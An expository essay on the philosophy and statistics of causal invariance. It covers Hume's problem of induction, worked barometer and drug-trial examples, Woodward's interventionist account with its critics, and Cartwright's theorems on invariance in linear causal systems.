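# Invariance and causation: whether causal claims say what stays fixed under intervention

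## Correlation, intervention and stability

A relation is invariant if it continues to hold under a stated class of changes. Philosophers, economists and statisticians have used invariance to explain how causation differs from correlation. A long-standing correlation can break down when someone changes one of the two quantities, but a causal relation, on this view, continues to hold when an outside intervention changes its variables. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* surveys a closely related family of theories, which treat causes as means of manipulating effects, and notes that they are popular among social scientists and statisticians. Rabel and Runge (2026), in *Symmetries and Causality*, find the idea of invariant mechanisms throughout current work on causal inference. They cite the computer scientist Judea Pearl, for whom causal knowledge consists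 of the extra assumptions that identify what stays the same when someone modifies a system.

### Hume's problem

The underlying worry goes back to the Scottish philosopher David Hume. His *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748) argues that experience shows one event following another but never anything that ties them together, so events "seem conjoined, but never connected". Someone who has eaten bread for years knows its colour and texture, and knows that loaves with those qualities have nourished people so far. But the senses do not reveal what in bread nourishes, so the expectation that tomorrow's loaf will nourish too goes beyond anything the eater has observed.

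Henderson's *The Problem of Induction* sets out Hume's argument as a dilemma about the principle that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Pure reasoning cannot prove the principle, because a change in the course of nature involves no contradiction. Anyone can conceive, for example, of a loaf that looks like bread but is poisonous. Reasoning from experience cannot prove it either, since all such reasoning already assumes it. Hume concluded that people infer the future from the past by custom, not argument. He did not want to stop them, but he wrote that "all experience becomes useless" if the past may be no rule for the future.

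In *Revisiting Hume in the 21st century*, the psychologists Ichien and Cheng combine the idea that people never observe causal relations with the idea that causal beliefs are worth having only if they still hold where people apply them. If both ideas are right, learners have to assume that some causes operate the same way where they learn about them and where they apply what they learned. Ichien and Cheng call this assumption causal invariance.

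The appeal to invariance does not answer Hume's sceptic. A relation that has survived fifty changes may fail at the next one, and expecting it to hold relies on the very inference from past to future that the sceptic questions. But people will go on making such inferences whatever philosophers decide, and invariance can more modestly help them judge which regularities are much safer to project than others. A falling barometer has preceded storms about as reliably as falling air pressure has, but only the regularity involving air pressure is any use to somebody who wants to change the weather. Hume himself thought the immediate use of the sciences was to teach people how to control future events by their causes.

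### The barometer

Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, uses the barometer to show what an intervention is, and a few numbers make the case exact. It has three variables, meaning quantities that can take different values. Let A be the distance by which air pressure has dropped below its usual level, S the strength of storms, and B the drop that shows on a barometer's dial. Suppose that

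S = 2A + e

B = A + u

where e stands for everything else that affects storms and u for the barometer's own errors. A, e and u are independent of one another and average zero. A has variance 1 (the variance is the average squared distance of a variable from its mean), and so does u.

Each line is a structural equation, which specifies how one variable gets its value from its direct causes, or causal parents. Algebra allows B = A + u to be rearranged as A = B − u, but the rearranged version is false as a structural equation because moving the dial does not change the air pressure. *Causal invariance in graphical models with latent variables* (2026) gives the general form, in which each variable is a fixed function of its causal parents and an independent random error. Invariance then means that the function and the distribution of the error stay the same when someone intervenes on the parents.

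A forecaster who doesn't know these equations has only records of S and B. The two are correlated, with strong storms tending to come with large drops on the dial. The regression slope of S on B is the slope of the straight line that best fits the data, and it measures the average difference in S between days on which B differs by one unit. It equals the covariance of S and B (the average product of their deviations from their means) divided by the variance of B. S and B share only A, so their covariance is 2 × 1 = 2. The variance of B is 1 + 1 = 2. The slope is therefore 1, and the forecaster predicts a storm as strong as the drop on the dial.

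Suppose the forecaster's office buys a poorer barometer, whose errors have variance 3. The covariance is still 2, but the variance of B rises to 4, so the slope of S on B falls to 0.5. Or suppose, as Woodward does, that someone chooses readings with a random number generator, moves the dial to each in turn and nails it in place. The reading is then independent of the air pressure, so the covariance and the slope are both zero. In both cases, the slope of S on A stays at 2.

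| Situation | Slope of S on B | Slope of S on A |
|---|---|---|
| Good barometer (u has variance 1) | 2 / (1 + 1) = 1 | 2 |
| Poorer barometer (u has variance 3) | 2 / (1 + 3) = 0.5 | 2 |
| Dial nailed at random values | 0 | 2 |

Nailing the dial is an intervention: a change to one variable, made from outside the system, that can affect a second variable only through the first. Not every way of moving the dial would count. A change in the air pressure would move it and bring storms as well, and an observer might then credit the barometer with the storms. The random numbers rule this out because they have no connection with the pressure. (Woodward's exact conditions on an intervention are longer.)

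The example also assumes that buying a new barometer changes the equation for B but not the equation for S. The assumption that one causal relation in a system can change while the others stay the same is called modularity. Economists use the word "autonomy" for a relation's capacity to survive changes elsewhere in the system. *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) treats both words as synonyms for invariance, as do many authors. The terms are worth distinguishing, since someone can doubt that real systems are modular without doubting that some relations in them are invariant.

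### Environments and shifts

Statisticians would call each row of the table an environment, meaning a setting, population or experimental condition from which one body of data comes. In *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, Bühlmann (2018) gives the examples of data from ten countries, where each country is an environment, and economic records split into successive time periods. The environments that matter most are usually the ones nobody has observed yet, such as the other countries or the future economy. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was fitted to and the data someone later uses it on.

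A shift can make the forecaster's rule, "storm equals dial", less accurate. The figures here are average squared errors, excluding the part that comes from e, which neither pressure nor barometer can predict. With the good barometer, the rule has an error of 2, against 4 for a forecaster who ignores the dial and always predicts the average. With the poorer barometer, the rule's error is 4, so the dial no longer helps anyone who does not refit the slope. If the nailed readings vary as much as the original ones did, the error is 6, and the forecaster would do better to ignore the dial. The barometer is a spurious predictor: it predicts the outcome in some environments, but its relation to the outcome changes in others.

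A spurious predictor may share a cause with the outcome, or it may be an effect of the outcome. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) illustrates the second case with an example from earlier work on machine learning, in which X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂. The environment sets a noise scale k, which determines the spread of both X₁ and the noise in Y, while the noise in X₂ always has variance 1. Regressing Y on X₁ alone gives a slope of 1 for every k. Regressing Y on X₂ alone gives a slope of k²/(k² + ½), which is about 0.67 when k is 1 and 0.89 when k is 2. With both predictors, the weights on X₁ and X₂ are equal when k is 1, but they are 0.2 and 0.8 when k is 2.

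Someone who can measure the air pressure gains nothing by also reading the barometer, but in this second example, adding X₂ to X₁ improves the prediction. When k is 1, it halves the average squared error. A method that only minimizes error on the data at hand will therefore use X₂, and will produce weights that fit one environment but are wrong for the next.

### Which changes?

The slope of S on A was 2 in every row, but every row varied only the barometer. In a drier region, the same drop in pressure might bring weaker storms, and the slope might be 1.5. Woodward writes in *Making Things Happen* (2003), as quoted by Lopez-Paz, that calling a relation invariant without naming the changes is saying "something incomplete". A relation's domain of invariance, in Woodward's terms, is the range of changes over which it continues to hold.

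He also distinguishes changes to the variables in the relation itself, as when somebody moves the dial, from changes in background conditions, which the relation does not mention. Newton's law of gravitation, for example, relates force to masses and distance. It has background stability because it still holds when the masses get a new colour or the stock market falls. It also holds, over a wide range, when someone alters the masses or moves them further apart.

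The distinction matters because any relation will survive background changes that have no causal bearing on it. Woodward's example is the generalization that all the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on 8 January 1999 are dimes. If this is true, it would still have been true had Mars been somewhere else or had China had different leaders. But it would not survive a change in the variables it relates, because a penny put in the pocket would not become a dime. So we learn very little from the fact that a relation has held under many changes unless we know whether any of those changes could have disrupted it.

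The relation between barometer readings and storms can look just as stable. Suppose that ten towns all use the good barometer and have equally variable weather, and differ only in the other influences on storms. The slope of S on B is then 1 in all ten, so the relation is invariant across every environment in the data. But in a town on an exposed coast, where A has variance 4, the slope is 1.6 with the same instrument. A causal relation can also have poor background stability. The effect of pressure on storms might vary a good deal with humidity, but pressure would still be a cause of storms wherever changing it changed them.

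### A weak thesis and a strong one

The claim that invariance marks causation has a weak form and a strong form, and authors often conflate them. *Philosophy-informed Machine Learning* (2025) states both together, offering invariance under intervention as a definition of causal structure and as a method for discovering it. The definition and the method need separate support.

In its weak form, the thesis is that invariance is evidence of causation. If the environments do not change the structural equation for an outcome or its error distribution, then the relation between the outcome and its causal parents must be the same in all of them. Bühlmann calls the proof trivial and credits the point to the economist Trygve Haavelmo, who was writing in 1943. But this argument goes from causation to invariance, and a researcher with data needs to infer causation from invariance. Statisticians began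 serious work on that inference only in 2016. It is harder because a spurious relation can also be invariant, as in the ten towns, where no amount of data from those towns will distinguish it from the causal one. *The Information-Theoretic Imperative* (2025) argues more generally that an association due to a hidden common cause can survive any set of shifts that does not disturb the common cause's influence. It proposes testing the surviving relations with targeted interventions. Where nobody can intervene, the strength of the evidence is limited by how varied the environments are.

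The strong form of the view is that invariance under intervention is what causal claims mean. Lopez-Paz quotes Woodward's statement in *Making Things Happen* that invariance under some appropriate set of interventions is "a necessary and sufficient condition" for a generalization to describe a causal relationship. The invariance has to hold only for some interventions, so the relation may break down under extreme ones. Woodward means this as an account of what causation is. In reply to the objection that he has mistaken a good test for causation for causation itself, he argues that the objection would succeed only if there were some other account of causation for the test to be a test of, and he denies that there is one. He adds that theories that leave intervention out have trouble explaining why experiments are such a good way of finding causes.

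Someone can accept the weak form and reject the strong one. A philosopher who thinks causation is a physical process, such as the transfer of energy, can agree that causal relations tend to survive intervention but regard that as a symptom of causation rather than its nature. Accepting the strong form does not make causes easy to find, because it concerns what would happen under interventions that perhaps nobody will ever carry out.

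Woodward is the main defender of the strong form. The philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright holds that invariance marks causes only in systems that meet certain conditions. The constraint view addresses what holds a relation fixed while the system around it changes, a question Woodward and Cartwright both leave partly open. A constraint here is a factor that limits which outcomes or changes are possible and is more fixed than what it limits. Rival accounts place causation in regularities or physical processes, or deny that fundamental physics contains causation. Statisticians have mostly worked with the weak form, looking for predictors whose relation to an outcome holds across environments. In disputes over economic policy, machine learning, prediction in new populations and everyday causal judgment, the evidence bears much more directly on the weak form than on the strong.

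## Woodward's view: a causal relation survives intervention

In *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, James Woodward (1997) proposed that an explanation needs a generalization that continues to hold when someone intervenes on its variables, whether or not anyone would call it a law. Most philosophers held that to explain something is to derive it from a law of nature, which made it puzzling that biologists, psychologists and economists explain a great deal. Few of their generalizations look like laws, because most have exceptions or hold only in certain places and periods. Woodward used "causes" and "explains" interchangeably in that paper, so his proposal is also an account of what makes a generalization causal. He developed it in later papers and in *Making Things Happen*, and returned to it in *Causation with a Human Face* (2021).

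### Four conditions on an intervention

In his 2000 paper, Woodward uses a drug trial to define an intervention. Let T be 1 if a patient gets the drug and 0 if not, and let R be 1 if the patient recovers and 0 if not. The experimenter's assignment of patients to groups is a third variable, I. It counts as an intervention on T with respect to R if it meets four conditions.

- M1: I changes T for this patient from what it would otherwise have been, and nothing else produces the change. A patient who was going to take the drug anyway has not undergone an intervention. The same individual must also be able to have either value. Woodward doubts that anyone can make sense of changing a raven into a trout, so a variable whose values are "raven", "trout" and "kitten" allows no interventions.
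- M2: According to the hypothesis under test, this change in T should change R. If the hypothesis is that any dose above 50 mg cures the disease, moving a patient from 60 mg to 80 mg tests nothing.
- M3: I changes R, if at all, only through T. This rules out a placebo effect, in which patients recover because they know they are in the treatment group. It allows for steps between T and R. If the drug works by killing a bacterium, the assignment will affect the bacterium too, and that does no harm to the trial.
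- M4: I is not correlated with other causes of R, apart from those on the path through T. This rules out a treatment group that was healthier from the start.

Without M4, a useless drug can appear to work. Suppose that 80% of mild cases and 40% of severe ones recover, with or without the drug. If three-quarters of the treated patients but only one-quarter of the untreated are mild cases, then 70% of the treated recover and 50% of the untreated. If half the patients in each group were mild cases, 60% of each group would recover. Woodward keeps M4 because he denies that every correlation has a causal explanation. If every correlation had one, M3 would presumably cover the cause of any such imbalance, and M4 would be redundant.

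None of the conditions mentions people, so a natural process that meets them is an intervention. Scientists call this a natural experiment. Older theories of this family relied on human action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses one by Peter Menzies and Huw Price, for whom A causes B if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. But a doctor can freely give a drug and produce only a placebo effect. The theory also has trouble accounting for causes that nobody can manipulate, such as the friction between continental plates that sets off earthquakes. Menzies and Price reply that seismologists can manipulate models that resemble the plates. As the encyclopedia entry points out, however, the resemblance has to be causal, and the theory was supposed to explain causation without presupposing it.

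Woodward avoids that problem but faces a related one. He accepts that the intervention relevant to a causal claim may be physically impossible. In such cases, it is hard to see how anyone could determine what would have happened if the intervention had occurred.

### The charge of circularity

M1 to M4 use causal language throughout. To intervene is to cause a change, and two of the conditions mention other causes of the outcome. Critics object that an account of causation cannot take causation for granted.

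Woodward replies that the definition of an intervention on T with respect to R does not presuppose that T causes R. An experimenter needs to know that the assignment determined who got the drug, and how the other causes of recovery were distributed between the groups. The words "if at all" in M3 leave open whether the drug has any effect. Researchers find out whether drugs work without knowing the answer beforehand, so they must have some such notion of intervention.

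This is a good reply to the charge that nobody could use the test. It means, as Woodward accepts, that people can test some causal claims only by assuming others, and that his account does not reduce causation to anything non-causal. *Non-Reductive Conceptual Analysis* describes a standard on which analysing a concept means giving its truth conditions in more fundamental terms, and by that standard Woodward has not analysed causation. The philosopher Henning Strandin thinks the theory looks like a conceptual analysis but cannot succeed as one. He suggests restating it so that it stays useful for causal reasoning but nobody could mistake it for an analysis. That would weaken the strong thesis, because people with quite different views of what causation is could all find the theory useful.

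Hall (2006), in *Comments on Woodward, "Making Things Happen"*, agrees that the circle is informative but thinks Woodward gave up on reduction too quickly. He builds an alternative on a proposal by Tim Maudlin. If Suzy throws a rock and a window breaks, for example, Hall starts with the complete physical state of the world at the moment of the throw, changes it only where Suzy is, so that she stands idle, and works out how the changed state would develop under the fundamental laws. If the window stays whole, it is true that it would not have broken without her throw. None of these steps mentions causes. Hall sets aside laws that involve chance, and also relativity, which does not allow talk of the state of the whole world at a time. He also needs a default to replace each event, such as Suzy standing idle instead of throwing.

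Hall wants his recipe to protect modellers from an easy mistake. Suppose a neuron C makes D fire, and D makes E fire, but C also blocks a fourth neuron, B, which would otherwise have made E fire. Using 1 for firing and 0 for silence, someone who leaves B out may write D = C and E = D, and wrongly conclude that E would have been silent without C. Hall's recipe gives E = 1 − C + CD, which correctly makes E fire when C is silent. An actual intervention on C would also expose the mistake, so the fault lies in the model rather than in M1 to M4.

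The recipe matters more for the objection that Woodward confuses causation with a test for it, since his reply assumed that there was no rival account. If Hall is right, the laws and the physical state of the world are more basic than claims about interventions and make those claims true. Woodward's 2000 paper also supports two competing readings. A footnote says that for Y to change under an appropriate intervention on X "just is what it is for X to cause Y". The main text says that what matters is the intrinsic character of the relation between X and Y, and that interventions provide "an extrinsic way of picking out" that character. If the main text is right, it is natural to identify causation with the intrinsic character and to treat the response to intervention as a sign of it, which is close to what his critics say.

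### Relations between changes

On Woodward's account, a generalization can be causal only if it describes how a change in one variable goes with a change in another. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, does this. Here P is now the pressure of a gas, V its volume, n the amount of gas, T its temperature and R a constant. One mole of gas in a rigid 25-litre container has a pressure of about 100 kilopascals at 300 kelvin, and heating it to 330 kelvin raises the pressure to about 110. Someone who explains the higher pressure by the heating and the gas law can also work out what the pressure would have been at 315 kelvin, or in a container half the size. Woodward thinks this makes the explanation a good one, because explaining an outcome means showing how it would have differed under different conditions.

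He contrasts this with the philosopher Carl Hempel's model, in which an explanation is a deduction from a law and a statement of the circumstances. The philosopher Wesley Salmon gave a counterexample that fits this model. All men who regularly take birth control pills fail to get pregnant; Mr Jones is a man who regularly takes them; so Mr Jones fails to get pregnant. The deduction is valid and the premises are true, but the pills are not the reason Mr Jones fails to get pregnant. Woodward distinguishes two readings of the generalization. It is true if it concerns only the men who take the pills, but then it does not relate changes in pill-taking to changes in pregnancy; it does relate them if it means that taking the pills affects whether men get pregnant, but that is false.

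The generalization about the dimes in Clinton's pocket has already failed its test. Under M2, that test had to use a penny, because the generalization predicts no change in a coin that is already a dime.

| Generalization | Change that tests it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| PV = nRT | Heat the gas at constant volume | Pressure rises as the law predicts |
| All the coins in Clinton's pocket are dimes | Put a penny in the pocket | It remains a penny |
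| Pills prevent pregnancy in men | Jones stops taking them | He still does not get pregnant |
| Pills prevent pregnancy in fertile, sexually active women | Ms Jones stops taking them | She may well get pregnant |

Woodward adds that if the pocket really did turn pennies into dimes, the generalization would be invariant, although it mentions one man and one day. Philosophers have often said that a law may not refer to particular things. But on a common reading, Aristotle thought it a law that falling bodies move towards the centre of the earth. Woodward finds it more plausible that Aristotle was wrong about the facts than that he misunderstood the concept of a law. Conversely, some accepted laws, such as the law that no material object can accelerate past the speed of light, do not relate changes, and Woodward denies that they provide causal explanations.

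### Why "some" interventions are enough

Woodward (2001), in *Law and Explanation in Biology*, requires a causal relation to hold only under some interventions on its variables. If it had to hold under all of them, there would be hardly any causal relations. He gives the example of a spring that obeys Hooke's law, F = −kX, where X is how far someone has stretched the spring, F is the force with which it pulls back and k is a constant. The law holds for moderate stretches, but a long enough stretch or extreme heat ruins the spring. It would be odd to conclude from this that stretching the spring never causes it to pull back.

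Taken literally, that is too generous. Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, construct a rule that passes and should not. In round numbers, Galileo's law of free fall is h = 5t², where h is the height of the drop in metres and t the time in seconds. Now consider

h + (h − 20)(h − 45) = 5t²

For a drop from 20 metres, the added term is zero and the rule correctly gives 2 seconds. It also correctly gives 3 seconds if someone raises the height to 45 metres, so it survives an intervention. But at 30 metres the left side is 30 + 10 × (−15) = −120, and no length of time satisfies the equation. Hitchcock and Woodward compare such a rule to a stopped watch that shows the right time twice a day. They suggest requiring that a relation hold for all values in some neighbourhood of the actual ones. This strengthens the test for quantities that vary continuously, but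 not for a variable with only two values, like T in the drug trial.

### Degrees of invariance, and laws

Above this threshold, invariance comes in degrees. Two relations are easy to compare when one's domain of invariance contains the other's. The van der Waals equation, which corrects the ideal gas law for the size of the molecules and the attraction between them, holds wherever the ideal gas law does and also in dense gases where that law fails. When two generalizations have domains that only partly overlap, or don't overlap at all, as many pairs do, Woodward appeals to the changes that matter most in a given science. Physicists, for instance, expect a fundamental law to hold when someone moves or rotates the whole system. Such expectations rest on what scientists have already discovered, so no neutral scale covers every subject.

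Fundamental laws lie at one end of this range, the spring is near the other, and the dimes are outside it. Woodward therefore treats laws as one kind of invariant generalization and sees no need to find laws behind every explanation. His main biological case is Mendel's law of segregation, by which half of an organism's sperm or egg cells carry one member of each pair of genes and half carry the other. The law has exceptions, since some genes end up in more than half of the cells. The philosopher John Beatty argued that it is not a real law, because natural selection produced the pattern and could undo it. Woodward thinks this makes no difference to its use in explanation. Biologists use the law to work out how a gene's frequency will change when its carriers are less likely to survive. This requires segregation in the population they are studying to stay the same when the gene's frequency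 or its effect on survival changes, and it usually does.

How widely a generalization applies is distinct from how wide its domain of invariance is. Every region of space contains background radiation at about 2.7 kelvin, left over from the early universe. But nobody could warm one region by warming another, so this generalization is true everywhere and not invariant at all. A rule about an unusual spring might be highly invariant even if the universe contained only one such spring. Invariance also differs from how firmly people believe a generalization. Most people are sure that no human beings live on other planets, but a colony on Mars would make that false.

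### Explanatory depth

Hitchcock and Woodward use degrees of invariance to say why some explanations go deeper than others. Near the earth's surface, Galileo's law is more exactly h = 4.9t². Newton's laws give

h = (GM / 2r²)t²

for short drops on any planet without air resistance, where G is the gravitational constant, M the planet's mass and r its radius. With the earth's mass and radius, the bracket comes to 4.9, and with those of Mars to about 1.86. A fall of 20 metres therefore takes about 2.0 seconds on the earth and 3.3 on Mars. Galileo's law depends on the earth's mass without mentioning it. Newton's laws turn the mass from a background condition into a variable, and so answer questions that Galileo's law cannot.

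This also resolves an apparent inconsistency. Woodward says background stability is not enough to make a generalization explanatory, since even the generalization about the dimes has plenty of it, yet greater background stability seems to make an explanation deeper. Hitchcock and Woodward answer that when a causal generalization fails under a background change, it has usually left out something on which the outcome depends. The remedy is to include it, sometimes by using finer variables. For example, the total water a plant receives over a season predicts its height badly if someone pours most of it on the last day, and a rule with a separate variable for each week's water would do better.

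Philip Kitcher holds a rival view, that good explanations derive many facts from few patterns of argument. Hitchcock and Woodward think this view cannot allow for depth. Kitcher rejects the birth control explanation because citing Jones's sex unifies more. But if an explanation fails whenever a more unifying one exists, then Galileo's law explains nothing, because Newton's laws unify more. And if a less unifying explanation can still be a shallow one, it is unclear why the pills do not provide a shallow explanation. An account avoids this dilemma if it sets a threshold for being an explanation at all and allows degrees of depth above it. Hitchcock and Woodward concede, however, that a rough rule fitted to local data may predict more accurately than a deeper theory.

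### Fragile causes and absences

Background stability affects how people regard single events as well as generalizations. Woodward (2006), in *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation*, takes the idea from David Lewis, a philosopher who analysed causation by what would have happened if the cause had not occurred. Suzy's rock hits a bottle and breaks it, and would still have done so in a slightly stronger wind or a few metres to the left. In a second case, Billy has promised to throw a rock if and only if Suzy scratches her nose. She scratches, he throws and the bottle breaks. The breaking depends on the scratch just as it did on the rock, but the dependence would vanish if Billy had stayed at home. Lewis calls this fragile kind of causation sensitive and the first kind insensitive.

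Each case involves two conditional claims, that the effect would occur with the cause and that it would not occur without it. Woodward argues that the stability of the first matters more to people's reactions. This helps with a long dispute about whether absences can be causes. On one view, causation requires a physical process running from cause to effect, so an absence can never be a cause. Another view requires only that the effect depend on the cause, which makes absences causes everywhere. According to *Invariance and Distinctions Within Causation*, Woodward's summary of part of his 2021 book, neither view matches what people tend to say. If someone dies locked in a room without food, people naturally say that the lack of food caused the death. Woodward would not have written a particular paragraph if a large meteor had hit him five minutes earlier, but few people would say that the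 absence of a meteor caused the paragraph.

His explanation is that a person with no food will die in almost any circumstances, whereas the absence of a meteor leads to that exact paragraph only if many other conditions also hold. A phone call might have changed the wording. But this explanation depends on choosing an effect that is easily disrupted. Suppose the effect is instead that Woodward was alive at the end of the day. Without a meteor, he would have been alive in nearly all ordinary circumstances, even if someone had phoned. This relation is about as stable as the one between starvation and death, yet it still sounds strange to say that the absence of a meteor caused him to be alive. Part of the difference must be that people normally have food and are not normally hit by meteors. Woodward grants that the effects of normality and stability are hard to separate.

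### Breadth and guidance

Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2018), in *Stability, Breadth and Guidance*, argue that talk of stability conflates two virtues, breadth and guidance. A claim has more breadth if it holds in more circumstances. Suppose a gene makes people take risks. "The gene causes bungee-jumping" is true only of carriers who can afford to jump and live near somewhere to do it, while "The gene causes risk-taking" holds in those circumstances and many others. A claim has more guidance if it makes explicit a condition that another claim leaves out. "High cholesterol causes heart disease" gains guidance if one specifies low-density cholesterol, the harmful kind. The new claim doesn't apply to any additional patients, because low-density cholesterol was already responsible in every case.

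The two can conflict. Suppose that a treatment usually cures patients with one variant of a gene, while among patients with another variant it cures some and harms others, and nobody can tell in advance which. Restricting the claim to the first variant is safer for a doctor deciding whom to treat, but it leaves out real cures. According to Blanchard and colleagues, Hitchcock and Woodward's account of depth covers only guidance. This seems right about changes in background conditions, which Hitchcock and Woodward turn into variables. It also shows that guidance is not strictly a kind of stability. A better description of the relation between cholesterol and heart disease improves people's knowledge of its domain of invariance without making the relation more robust.

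### How much does invariance contribute?

Woodward's minimal test counts some strange things as causes. The philosopher Joshua Knobe, in *Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions*, describes Samantha, who lives in a society that denies schooling to people with dark skin. Her genes give her dark skin, and she cannot read. An intervention on the genes would have changed whether she could read, so they pass the test. Most people would still be reluctant to say that her genes caused her illiteracy. Woodward agrees that the claim is defective or misleading, and he thinks this is because the relation would disappear in a society without racism.

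So at the threshold, the word "invariance" adds very little. If a relation between X and Y holds under at least one intervention that tests it, that just means at least one intervention on X would change Y in the way the relation implies. This is a claim about dependence, and apart from the neighbourhood requirement, one case is enough to make it true. It still separates causes from mere correlates, such as the barometer and the storm, and distinguishes cause from effect. It can do this without requiring the relation to be durable, because M3 and M4 ensure that nothing else is responsible for the change in Y.

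In Woodward's later writings, whether X causes Y is a yes-or-no question, but causal relations can be more or less stable, and the degree matters. He prefers stable relations on practical grounds, because people can rely on them in new circumstances. That is a good reason to look for them, but it does not make stability part of what the word "cause" means. No relation is stable under every change, so people have to decide which changes to consider. Knobe argues that their values influence this choice, and that they think of a society without racism because it would be better, even if they consider it very unlikely. Woodward accepts the point but insists that whether a relation would survive a given change is an objective matter. Two people could then agree on which changes a relation would survive and still disagree about whether to blame Samantha's genes, because only one of them considered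 what would happen without the racism.

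## Cartwright's view: invariance marks causes only under certain conditions

Woodward defended the link between causation and invariance mostly with examples. In *Two Theorems on Invariance and Causality*, Cartwright (2003) set out to prove it. She complains that philosophers use "intervention", "invariance" and "causal claim" in several senses, and that some combinations of these senses make the thesis false. She defines two versions of each term, which gives eight possible questions. She answers three of them, two with yes and one with no.

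### Causal laws in a linear system

The proofs cover only systems in which each effect is a weighted sum of its causes and nothing happens by chance. The barometer fits if its errors count as quantities in the system. Let W be the strength of a weather front, measured by the drop in air pressure it produces. The other letters keep their meanings: A for air pressure, S for storms, B for the dial, and u and e for the other influences on B and S. The laws are

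A c= W

S c= 2A + e

B c= A + u

The sign "c=" marks a causal law, with the effect on the left and its causes on the right. Cartwright takes such laws as given and doesn't think anyone can reduce them to facts about what happens to be true. Her theorems can therefore show that invariance and causation go together, but not that causation consists in invariance.

She makes six assumptions. The first is that every causal law is also true as an ordinary equation. Second, causation runs one way, so if A causes S, S does not cause A. Third, an effect has only one set of weights for a given set of causes. Fourth, replacing a cause in a law with its own causes gives another causal law, so S c= 2W + e is also a law. Fifth, any two laws for the same effect must agree after enough of these replacements.

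The remaining assumption, and the most important, is that quantities are functionally related only if the relation follows from causal laws. This is narrower than the claim that every correlation has a causal explanation, which Woodward rejects, because it concerns only exact equations. But it still excludes many systems, such as one that includes both a patient's total cholesterol and the amount of each kind, since the total equals the sum of those amounts by definition, not because of any causal law. Without the assumption, an equation might be true for no causal reason, and the proof would give no grounds for expecting an intervention to disrupt it.

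### Replacing a law

One way to test for a variable's effects is to replace the law that governs it, which Cartwright calls causal-law variation. To test B, the experimenter replaces the law for B with B = b, for some chosen value b, and also deletes any law that traces an influence through B. Setting A at 5, for instance, deletes both A c= W and S c= 2W + e, because the front no longer affects storms once something else fixes the pressure. The law S c= 2A + e stays. An equation is invariant in a variable if it remains true whatever value the variable is given in this way.

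An equation is causally correct if it records one of nature's causal laws. According to Theorem 1, an equation that is true in the original system is causally correct if and only if it is invariant in all its right-hand variables, singly and in any combination.

Two equations show what the theorem excludes:

S = 2B − 2u + e

S = A + W + e

Both equations are true. The first comes from rearranging the barometer's law, and the second from splitting 2A into A + A and replacing one A with W. Suppose W is 1 and u and e are 0, so A and B are 1 and S is 2. If someone sets the dial at 5, the storm still has strength 2, but the first equation gives 10. If something sets the pressure drop at 5 while the front stays at 1, the storm has strength 10, but the second equation gives 6. The first equation would still hold under any change in u or e, which is why the theorem requires a test of every right-hand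 variable. The theorem can also require invariance under all values, where Woodward requires it only under some, because a linear law holds at every value, whereas a spring's law fails when the spring is stretched too far.

The proof that a correct equation is invariant is short. Suppose that an equation is correct and that A is among the causes it lists. Setting A deletes only laws that have A as their effect and laws in which A's own causes have replaced A. The equation is neither kind of law, so it remains. Cartwright calls this half of the theorem trivial and attributes the result to the definition of an intervention. Kawalec (2013), in *Cartwright's Approach to Invariance under Intervention*, objects to that definition. He argues that an approach to causation based on research procedures allows only a more limited notion of intervention, under which this half of the theorem fails for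 a class of cases.

For the converse, suppose that an equation survives every test but is true and incorrect, because it lists something that isn't a cause or gives a cause the wrong weight. By the last assumption, it must follow from causal laws in the test systems as well as in the original. The derivation cannot use the added law B = b, since b differs from one test to the next. So the equation must follow from laws that no test deletes, and none of these can have a right-hand variable of the equation as its effect. S = 2B − 2u + e fails when B is set, because deriving it requires the law for B, which setting B deletes.

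Cartwright then shows that the surviving laws are never enough to derive an incorrect equation. If two different laws for S use only the right-hand variables, they must agree after replacements, so something in one law causes something in the other. A test will then delete one of them, as setting A deletes S c= 2W + e. That leaves a single correct law, from which no incorrect equation follows. If a derivation uses variables that are not in the equation, she eliminates them one at a time until the derivation reduces to the simple case.

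### Changing a value

A researcher may never see a system with one law replaced, so Cartwright considers a second kind of variation, in which the laws stay the same and only the values change. Each variable then needs its own special cause, which can take any value regardless of the values of the other special causes. W, u and e are the special causes of A, B and S respectively. Cartwright calls such systems "epistemically convenient". To vary B, a researcher compares two situations that differ in u but have the same W and e.

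The table sets e at 0 throughout.

| Situation | W | A | u | B | S | 2B − 2u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Law for B replaced by B = 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| u raised by 1, laws unchanged | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| u and W both raised by 1, laws unchanged | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Raising u does not expose the false cause in S = 2B − 2u + e, although replacing the law for B did. The equation follows from the laws, which are all still in force, so it must remain true. Invariance under changes of value therefore does not mark causes, because every true equation passes this test, including those in which one effect of a common cause appears as the cause of another.

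Its replacement should suit what researchers normally have, an incomplete list of causes. They write a regression equation such as S = B + R, where R is a remainder uncorrelated with B. The weight of 1 on B is the slope from the good barometer, and R equals A + e − u. Because R makes up any difference between S and B, it makes little sense to ask whether the equation is invariant. Cartwright asks instead whether the weights are right. They are right if they match those in some causal law and none of that law's other causes is an effect of a cause on the list. So S = 2W + R is correct although it omits the air pressure, through which the front affects S.

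Theorem 2a states the test for such equations. Write ΔS for the difference in S when the special cause of one right-hand variable changes and every other special cause stays fixed. For an equation S = w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + … + R, the weights are correct if and only if

ΔS = w₁ΔX₁ + w₂ΔX₂ + …

for changes of any size in the special cause of each right-hand variable. When u rises by 1, B rises by 1, so S = B + R predicts a storm stronger by 1. The storm does not change, and the equation fails. S = 2A + R passes, since raising W by 1 raises A by 1 and S by 2.

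Correct equations pass the test because changing a listed cause does not disturb the omitted ones. To prove the converse, Cartwright starts with the right-hand variable that comes last in the causal order. Changing its special cause does not change the other right-hand variables, so the prediction can be correct only if the weight on that variable is correct. She then repeats the argument for each earlier variable, working backwards.

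She credits Woodward with the idea behind this test but thinks that "invariance" is no longer a natural name for it. That seems right, since the test checks whether an equation gives the correct size of a dependence.

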